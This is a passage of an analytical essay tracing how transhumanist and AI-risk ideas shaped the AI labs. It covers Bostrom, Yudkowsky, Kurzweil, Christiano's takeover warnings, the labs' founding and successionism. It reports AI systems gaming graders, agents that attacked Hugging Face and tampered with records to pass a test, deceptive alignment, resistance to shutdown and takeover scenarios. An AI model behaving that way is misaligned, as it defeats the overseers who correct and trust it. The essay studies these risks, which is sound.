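He also proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose that a permanent ban on advanced technology would be perfectly safe for everyone alive, while going ahead has a 90% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of a flourishing posthuman future. Under Maxipok, going ahead is the better choice, because it has a 10% chance of avoiding existential disaster, while the ban has none, since it would itself be an existential disaster. A bioconservative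 who accepted the same probabilities would choose the ban. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what counts as a loss.

A temporary halt is very different under Maxipok. Waiting a century would be better than going ahead now if it raised the chance of success from 10% to 20%. But Bostrom notes that nearly everyone alive today would die during the wait. If a desirable future has to include many of the people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years away would count as a major existential risk. He leaves open whether it does, and the question still divides people who want to cure ageing soon from people who want AI companies to slow down.

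Bostrom called Maxipok a suggestion, one that other moral aims can limit. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and shouldn't dominate anyone's thinking. His rough ranking of bangs by probability put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

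Bostrom's advice, surprising now, was to develop superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with all the others, especially those of nanotechnology. This is a more careful version of the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's plan, and Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and thanks Brian Atkins for comments. But the argument works only if the dangers of superintelligence stay about the same however long people prepare. If another twenty years of safety research would halve them, developing it early would be more dangerous than waiting, and Bostrom doesn't account for that difference.

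*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) offers an improved classification of existential risks that refers to "technological maturity" instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity means having close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could achieve. People who find the word "posthuman" off-putting may prefer this version, but it still treats permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

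### From the Summits to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until it closed in 2024. Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, lists physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic alongside philosophy in Bostrom's background. The institute applied a similar mix of subjects to questions that people had mostly discussed on mailing lists. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence.

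The Singularity Institute reached a wider public through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Kurzweil helped start and the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. According to MIRI, its topics included brain–computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. Talks on the same day could cover both curing old age and human extinction. During these years Yudkowsky also wrote the essays that led to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI.

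The blog brought the institute's concerns to people who had no particular interest in transhumanism. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim simply as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. *Beyond the Reach of God* and its companion essays had prepared readers for that change of tone. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a writer for the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that several people had asked whether donating to the institute was worthwhile. The writer knew of the institute mainly from blogs, and was drawn to the community because many of its members thought hard about how to do as much good as possible.

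At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation co-founded by Kurzweil, and then changed its name. Yudkowsky explains on his website that "Singularity" had acquired unsavoury connotations, and that the kind he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the case for AI risk its standard form. One of its main claims, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky had already drawn this conclusion from his idea of optimisation processes. Another is that very different goals call for similar means. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better if they had more resources and nobody switched them off or changed their goals. A system that understood this might behave well while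 it was weak and stop doing so once nobody could correct it. The book discusses uploading and brain implants as possible routes to superintelligence, but these arguments don't depend on either.

### Where they parted from Kurzweil

Kurzweil shared a stage with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but he expects the superintelligence of 2045 to be mostly enhanced humanity. They think of superintelligence as an agent separate from us, with goals that may conflict with ours.

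They also disagreed about speed. Kurzweil extrapolates from the long, fairly steady fall in the price of computing. Muehlhauser (2012), who led the Singularity Institute at the time, does not assume that Moore's law will continue or that faster hardware will produce better software. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the important quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself.

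Suppose that each improvement lets an AI find *k* more of the same size, where *k* is a number nobody has measured. If *k* is 0.9, the process stops after ten improvements in total, counting the first. If *k* is 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the fiftieth round after the first brings more than a hundred improvements. A small change in *k* can therefore make the difference between a modest gain and an explosion, and nobody could predict the explosion from a curve of past computer prices.

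The speed matters for safety because people usually make technology safe by correcting its failures. Gradual growth gives them many small failures to learn from, but after a sudden jump, the first serious failure could be one they have no chance to correct. Progress since 2014 has mostly been closer to the gradual growth Kurzweil described, with many systems released publicly and many mistakes made in public. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that this might not last. Kurzweil also now expects AI to far surpass the human level as soon as it reaches it, so the two sides are closer on this point than they were.

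Their third disagreement is about where a machine's values come from. Kurzweil thinks they will come from us, since AI grows out of human civilisation and people keep the versions they like. Yudkowsky thought that engineers would have to specify the right values precisely, and that an almost correct specification could still be disastrous. Language models partly support Kurzweil's view, because they learned a great deal about human morality from ordinary writing, without anyone having to define fairness in code. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, a problem Yudkowsky had found in his own theory.

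### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply

The best-known early objection to Kurzweil came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at a conference. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him they might soon be possible.

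Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves, so a single mistake or attack could spread without limit. These technologies also don't require rare materials or large factories, so a small group might eventually need only knowledge to use them. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment.

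In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil accepts much of this description, but he rejects broad relinquishment. He argues that it would abandon treatments that sick people need, take a totalitarian government to enforce, and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it while nobody developed defences. He does support narrow bans, for example on nanobots that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Although he and Joy disagreed about how much knowledge is too dangerous to publish, they wrote an article together for *The New York Times* in October 2005 criticising the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

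Kurzweil's favourite evidence that defence can work is the computer virus. Viruses copy themselves and grow more sophisticated every year, yet protective software has kept them a nuisance. But this defence works by trial and error. A new virus does some damage, engineers study it, and the next update stops it. Bostrom points out that nobody can learn this way from an existential disaster. He still agrees with Kurzweil that bans are weak, and proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

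The case is harder for AI, as Kurzweil admitted in 2005. He wrote that there could be no absolute protection against strong AI, because a greater intelligence would get around any barrier a lesser one had built. He trusted an open market to introduce the technology in small steps, each of which people could accept or refuse. That would help with faults customers can see, but it would do little about an AI that pleased its users while deceiving them, since the market would reward it.

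Kurzweil's treatment of AI in the "Peril" chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer* is much closer to that of safety researchers. He distinguishes between people misusing an AI, an AI pursuing a badly chosen goal, and an AI that learned the wrong goal in training. He describes several proposed remedies, including one in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. He remains optimistic, and he still thinks the most important protection is to keep human institutions in good order, because AI will reflect the values of the society that makes it. His discussion of technical remedies suggests that he no longer expects AI to take on those values by itself.

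### Does the case still need transhumanism?

Turing's and Wiener's warnings both came decades before there was an organised transhumanist movement, and Wiener's is even closer to the modern argument. In a 1960 article for *Science*, he used a draughts program that could beat its programmer to show that machines can behave in ways their designers don't understand. He added that if people can't intervene quickly enough in what a machine does, they had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, replied the same year that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. His answer was reasonable for programs that people wrote line by line, but it doesn't fit systems that acquire their behaviour through training.

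Most current warnings start from how AI systems are trained. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. He was struck that thousands of copies of a network can each study different material and then combine what they learned, while people can pass knowledge to each other only slowly, in words.

In November 2026 Hinton introduced three lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Wiblin (2026) introduces and reprints the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano begins by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth,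 and people can no longer stop them.

Christiano starts from how developers score a model's work. Suppose a model passes 60% of its tasks by working honestly and would pass 90% by cheating if nobody noticed. If graders catch fewer than a third of the cheats, cheating earns the higher average score, and training will tend to strengthen it. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but the cheating they miss still earns a reward. According to Wiblin, Christiano reports that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

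Christiano's main example is the incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer-security skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the agents also tampered with records, and that they did all this to get a good mark. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded much as an attempted takeover would. He also says that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely, which are large differences from a real takeover attempt. The incident is strong evidence that training can produce determined cheating, but only indirect evidence that it will produce a desire to take control.

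Christiano says that he has no quantitative model and that any figure he gives is a subjective opinion. Infobae notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said the chance of a takeover would be roughly a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but he hoped it would be much lower in practice. One reason for his alarm is a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in the year to November. Infobae also repeats a suspicion reported by *Gizmodo* that urgency helps safety organisations raise money, though *Gizmodo* thought it cynical to leave the explanation there.

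Christiano is not confident about the remedies either. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says that human feedback "will probably break down at some point" as a training method, and puts the chance that his own research centre succeeds closer to 10% than 50%. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence of a slowdown coming within four years.

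This reasoning rests only on the claims that companies will build very capable systems, that training doesn't reliably give these systems the intended aims, and that people might be unable to stop them. It doesn't require enhancement, uploading, a posthuman future or an overnight jump in intelligence. Even if nobody cared about later generations, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people would justify a large effort to prevent it, because it amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

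This history is still visible in the field's people and ideas. Christiano wrote a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Hinton often says that an AI will seek control because control helps with almost any goal, which is one of the main arguments of *Superintelligence*. Some critics are suspicious of the arguments because of their transhumanist origins. Those origins are a fair reason to check the arguments carefully, but Wiener reached the central one without help from transhumanists.

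Transhumanist premises make more difference to what should happen after the danger has passed. MIRI now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, the kind of rule that Yudkowsky planned to evade in 2000. A bioconservative could support the same agreement and hope that it is permanent. But MIRI's 2024 update says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It adds that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want people to enhance their own intelligence first, perhaps by uploading, and leave the safety problem to the smarter people who result.

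## How far have these ideas shaped the companies building AI?

The people who first worried about superintelligence knew the first founders of companies trying to build it, and sometimes introduced them to investors. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this circle and now criticises it, makes the strongest claim about the connection. In Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, Torres says that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all "directly emerged" from a group of seven movements centred on transhumanism.

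Evidence that a founder read transhumanist books does not establish that those ideas shaped the company. Many engineers must have read Kurzweil and continued doing work unrelated to AI. Beliefs are a more plausible cause when people acted on them before there was much money in AI, or gave up money for them later, and when people who didn't share them acted differently.

### Shane Legg reads Kurzweil

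Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, is the clearest case. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says he formed his beliefs about AGI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took two claims from the book, that computing power would grow exponentially for decades and that the quantity of data in the world would too. He then reasoned as follows:

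1. The more computing power and data there are, the more valuable an algorithm becomes if it can make use of both.
2. So people will have a growing incentive to look for such algorithms, and will probably find them.
3. Better algorithms make computing power and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment.
4. During the 2020s, developers should be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.
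5. That should start to unlock AGI, with about a 50% chance by 2028.

This describes what happened better than Kurzweil's 2005 account, which relied on brain scans for the software. The fourth step happened early in the decade, at least for language. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day for 70 years takes in about 770 million words in total, while OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on roughly 300 billion words and pieces of words.

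In 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. If the years are counted from 2011, the median is about 2027. TIME reports that he had taken the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate on machine intelligence, when most AI researchers dismissed such predictions.

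Conviction alone was not enough, though. Legg's former boss Ben Goertzel, a committed transhumanist, had tried to build a thinking machine at a company called Webmind in the late 1990s, but the company ran out of money in 2001.

### Money from the Singularity Summit

In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to start a company to build AGI, but few investors were interested in AI of any kind. They found one, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000 and spoke at its 2009 Summit in New York, where more than 800 people attended and a weekend ticket cost $498 (Forbes, 2009). According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, he also funded the conference.

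Hassabis gave a talk at the 2010 Summit on a neuroscience approach to building AGI (DeepMind, 2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under 14, talked to Thiel about chess at a party in Thiel's house. He expected to have about a minute and wanted to intrigue Thiel rather than pitch to him, according to a news report that Coggle reproduces. Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind. By the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Thiel's firm owned more of it than the three founders combined.

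Thiel's motives were probably mixed. His donations to a non-profit institute are better evidence of interest in the ideas than his investment in DeepMind, because donations bring no financial return. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, though wider acceptance would have pleased someone who invested out of belief in the ideas.

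Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another donor to the institute, had a smaller part in funding DeepMind. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who appears to be Tallinn says his fund invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Hassabis had already designed successful computer games and published well-known research on memory, so he might have found money elsewhere. But he wanted to build AGI, and at the Summit he met a rich man who didn't find the idea ridiculous. In 2010 there were few other places where that meeting could have been arranged.

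### Kurzweil at Google

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, hired Kurzweil in December 2012 to help computers understand language. Kurzweil had asked Page to invest in a company based on his book *How to Create a Mind*, and Page persuaded him to pursue the idea at Google instead. His group's work included Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails.

In the same month, Google won an auction for the services of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose neural network had recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid, and Metz and colleagues report that the bidding reached $44 million before Hinton stopped it. The network's performance gave the companies a reason to bid whether or not they believed in a Singularity.

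Hinton's hiring mattered much more to Google's technology than Kurzweil's. Other Google researchers produced the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Kurzweil's appointment is good evidence of Page's sympathies, but it had little visible effect on how Google builds AI.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Fear of advanced AI had more to do with the founding of OpenAI than Kurzweil's hopes did. Musk had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligent machine could follow people to Mars and destroy them there. He lost his stake when Google bought the company, and he and Page had fallen out over whether machines would be good for humanity. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

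Altman explained his reasoning in an email to Musk that May, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI existed to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Both messages were private, so they were probably not meant as advertising.

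Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei thought a $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial, and that he and others had tried to get the board to remove Altman. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud, led the second. Both men had given money to reduce the risks of AI.

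These founders shared a belief that AGI was coming and could be catastrophic, and they came to it largely through Bostrom, Yudkowsky and people near them. That influence is real but limited, because someone can fear AGI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

Fear of an AI catastrophe also gave founders a reason to build AI themselves. Suppose a founder thinks that a careless rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that her own company would have a 10% chance. If she enters the race and is equally likely to finish first, the risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies rush, adding five percentage points to each figure, the risk returns to 20%, the same as if she had stayed out. Torres makes a similar criticism, that people worried about AGI keep joining the race because each group thinks the others are less responsible.

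### What the leaders' essays keep

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the present stage, in which AI helps people do AI research, a "larval" form of self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media about whether AI had begun to improve itself, as Altman claimed.

Altman thinks the Singularity feels from inside much like crossing the event horizon of a large enough black hole, where an astronaut would notice nothing special. He writes that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve. This is very close to Kurzweil's view, and like Kurzweil, Altman goes on to describe what lies beyond the horizon, in the 2030s. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman's essay tries to persuade people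 that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is more guarded in tone but in some ways closer to transhumanism. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and thinks lifespans might reach 150 years. People might then reach longevity escape velocity, though he says biology may not allow it. He also hopes for "biological freedom", meaning that people would control their own weight, appearance and reproduction. This is nearly the same as the morphological freedom transhumanists have defended since the 1990s.

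He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow change. He also dislikes it when leaders of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) emphasizes danger. Its title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei now counts enhancement and uploading among the things that might go wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

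| Kurzweil's claim | Altman (2025) | Amodei (2024 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves exponentially | Accepts it | Accepts it for AI, but expects slower effects in the world |
| AI reaches human level by 2029 | Says digital superintelligence is close | Expects it sooner, perhaps by 2027 |
| People merge with machines | Thinks some people will choose to "plug in" | Doesn't rely on it, and finds some risks of uploading disquieting |
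| Medicine overcomes ageing | Says little about it | Hopes for it, with caveats |
| Intelligence spreads through the universe | Mentions space colonisation as a possibility | Leaves it out, partly to avoid sounding like science fiction |

The closest parallel to Kurzweil is the way Amodei argues about dates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him saying that if the exponential trend continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. His trend covers about a decade, compared with more than a century for Kurzweil's, but it tracks what AI can do, which is more relevant than the price of a calculation, which Kurzweil tracks. Amodei also says that the trend might not continue.

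He is less cautious about the direction of history. Quartz quotes him calling the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and elsewhere in the essay he suggests it was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. A company that spends billions of dollars to bring something about is poorly placed to tell whether it would have happened anyway, and Kurzweil's "destiny" has the same weakness.

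Hassabis has sometimes gone further than either of them. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reports his hope that people would start colonising the galaxy in 2030. Kurzweil doesn't expect civilisation to expand beyond the solar system until early in the next century. Hassabis may only have meant that the age of abundance would begin around 2030, since anything launched that year would take at least four years to reach even the nearest star.

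Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has moved in the opposite direction from Kurzweil, who hopes that future machines will be conscious and count as human. Fortune quotes Suleyman as saying that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. DeepMind's founders therefore don't share one view of what they were building towards.

### Words that outgrew their meaning

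The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002, according to TIME, and popularised it with Goertzel. Legg means a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. OpenAI's charter instead describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a threshold that an excellent advertising system could meet.

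"Singularity" has become similarly loose. Hassabis ended Google's annual developer conference in May 2026 by telling the audience, "We're at the foothills of the singularity," a line he and his colleagues had debated including. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he says the word means "the era that we're in" to him, a definition that makes the Singularity's arrival almost certain. NDTV's *Google's AI Boss Hints Bots May Surpass Human Intelligence Soon* reports that several experts think AGI has become a marketing pitch, but casts doubt on that explanation for a remark by someone as respected as Hassabis.

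The US government uses the term "superintelligence" more loosely than any company does. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. A program that sorts tax forms could therefore count as Super Intelligence. The order shows that the term now carries prestige, but it isn't evidence that officials expect superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

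So vocabulary is weak evidence of belief. Private messages and costly choices are much stronger.

### Should AGI be the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the research community to give up AGI as its guiding goal. Two of the paper's authors work at Google, which owns DeepMind. They identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People think they agree about the goal because they use the same word.
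- Vague goals produce experiments that nothing could refute.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck selects goals that lack merit.
- "Generality" lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for.
- The field excludes people and disciplines that should help to set its aims.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend several specific goals in place of one grand one. They also discuss defining AGI better, which a Google DeepMind group that included Legg tried in 2023 with a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars. They accept that this helps, but they think people like AGI precisely because it offers a single, unifying vision, so a better definition wouldn't produce a variety of goals.

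Their case against vagueness is strong, and the $100 billion definition supports it, but their case against generality is weaker. General-purpose models have proved useful for a wide range of tasks, from writing software to proving theorems, which suggests that breadth was a productive goal. Their own example of a bad choice of goals can also be used against them. They point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades because it was unfashionable. AGI was also unfashionable in 2010, and the variety of research they recommend should have included some work on it.

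Most researchers outside the companies don't seem to share the goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Asked to choose, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Even at DeepMind, TIME found in 2023 that an internal discussion group for people interested in AGI had about 600 members, a quarter of the staff. Membership is a poor measure of belief, but it seems that a company can pursue AGI while many of its employees think mainly about their current projects.

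### Decisions that cost something

Legg used to talk to DeepMind job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He told TIME that many people found this "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to see how comfortable they were with ideas beyond the state of the art. These conversations must have put off some good candidates. They also gave early staff a reason to think of AGI as a practical aim when most of their profession did not.

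The sale of DeepMind is stronger evidence, because it suggests the founders cared about more than money. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered them more than Google did but would not accept their conditions, which were a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Google agreed and paid $650 million.

The conditions did not hold up well. The ethics board met in August 2015 but never gained real control over DeepMind's technology, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

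OpenAI's beliefs also shaped its structure more than its later conduct. It began as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first. In November 2023 its board removed Altman because, according to Metz and colleagues, directors no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors and employees objected, and he returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to put the mission ahead of the business, but by then the company depended on people who wanted the business to continue.

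### Would it have happened anyway?

When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said it was hard to judge. He said the company had made AGI safety more respectable but had struggled to hire anyone to work on it. Its first safety researcher, in about 2013, agreed to work only part-time because he feared harming his career. Legg thought DeepMind had sped up AI somewhat, but that much of the progress would soon have happened without it, because several groups often reach the same idea at the same time.

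The history of deep learning supports him. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s because he wanted to know how the brain learns. His 2012 result would have attracted Google, Microsoft and Baidu even if transhumanism had never existed. The companies already had the data and the customers, and image recognition had obvious uses.

A second result gave companies a reason to spend far more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's prediction error, *L*, falls smoothly as the computing power used in training, *C*, increases, if the model and its data grow too:

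*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Under the scaling law, ten times the computing power lowers a model's error by about 11%, and reductions of that size brought large gains in what models could do. On Kurzweil's curve, computing gets cheaper over time and a company can wait, but the scaling law ties progress to spending, so a company that spends more can have a better model now.

Companies that shared these beliefs still made different decisions about scale. Legg had expected since 2001 that huge amounts of data and computing power would make AGI possible, yet the review of Mallaby's biography says DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. OpenAI's researchers scaled further because their experiments kept working. But belief and evidence are hard to separate here, because people who think a bigger network might become generally intelligent are more likely to fund the experiments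 that show how far bigger networks improve.

Once AI research began to show results, commercial investment soon far exceeded what the early believers had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was more than 400 times what Thiel and his firm first put into DeepMind, and in 2023 Microsoft committed about $10 billion more. The companies also moved into products that are hard to trace to a theory of cosmic evolution. In autumn 2025, for example, Altman used his blog to explain how OpenAI might share revenue with the owners of characters that people put into videos made with its Sora app.

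Governments also had a motive to develop AI, which was competition with other countries. In 2017, a year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance". *Timeline of the AGI Movement* still treats the ideology of AGI as a core driver, and argues that its origins in a small subculture suggest it didn't begin as a cover for profit or power. That argument is convincing for the years before 2012, but AGI has since attracted many people who would have willingly competed over something else. The industry would probably carry on much as before if every transhumanist left.

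The early believers may still have affected the timing of AI development, which matters a great deal if safety research needs years to catch up. AlphaGo, which helped start the competition between states, came from a company that might not have existed without the Summit. Nobody can say whether this brought today's AI forward by one year or five.

The influence of these ideas on the companies' current plans is harder to judge, because belief and commercial interest now favour the same work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that designs and develops its own successor, which is step 3 of I. J. Good's argument, though Anthropic says this is not inevitable. OpenAI published two pieces on the subject on one day in September 2026, and the programmer Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was "their new AGI". Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls the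 automation of AI research both the default story of progress and the strategy of those pursuing it, but denies that it would be enough to produce superintelligence. Companies would build AI that writes software anyway, since customers pay well for it. There would be stronger evidence of influence if a company gave up revenue to pursue self-improvement, or to avoid it, as DeepMind's founders once gave up Facebook's money.

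## Should machines be allowed to succeed humanity?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named it, but the idea is decades older. Successionists share much of Kurzweil's picture of the future, including a superintelligence that spreads through space. But Kurzweil expects people to become the machines, which is why he can call future machines human, while successionists don't need anyone to become a machine. Some successionists only want people to give up control of the future, while others would accept people disappearing.

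### Mind children and artilects

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early and influential statement of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have taken its place. People pass on genes and a growing body of knowledge stored in brains, libraries and computers. That knowledge still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of this work every year. Once they can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture can go on evolving without us. Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with clay crystals and that DNA later displaced them.

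Moravec thought of the robots as our children and therefore didn't see their takeover as a defeat. He also described how people might move their own minds into machines, so the future he imagined could include Kurzweil's route.

Hugo de Garis, who was building an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, expected the question to start a war. He uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who want to stop them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. To the Cosmists, an 80-year human life looks "puny" in a universe billions of years old, and building gods would give scientists a religion of their own. In a 2001 essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he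 describes their goal as "the next rung up the ladder of dominant species". The Terrans answer that the Cosmists are gambling with everyone's lives, because artilects might exterminate people as pests.

Kurzweil is a Cyborg in this scheme, and he and de Garis argued about it on a BBC programme. Some Cyborgs hope that the conflict will end if everyone becomes an artilect. De Garis thinks the Terrans would refuse, because to them an advanced Cyborg is hardly different from an artilect.

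De Garis predicts that billions will die, extrapolating from the Napoleonic wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are far too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as either world war. He also polls audiences informally at the end of his talks, asking whether humanity should build artilects (godlike machines) despite the risk. The vote usually falls between 40/60 and 60/40. These audiences aren't typical of the public, but it seems that a good number of them would accept the risk. De Garis says he is deeply torn himself.

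### Sutton, Faggella and the accelerationists

The most distinguished successionist today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argues that succession is inevitable:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
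3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that control will pass to AI or to augmented humans. Patel accepts all four steps, but the first proves less than Sutton needs, because although the world has no government, nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the decades since Dolly the sheep. The fourth step is plausible for machines with aims of their own, but less clear for a machine that answers questions extremely well and has no such aims.

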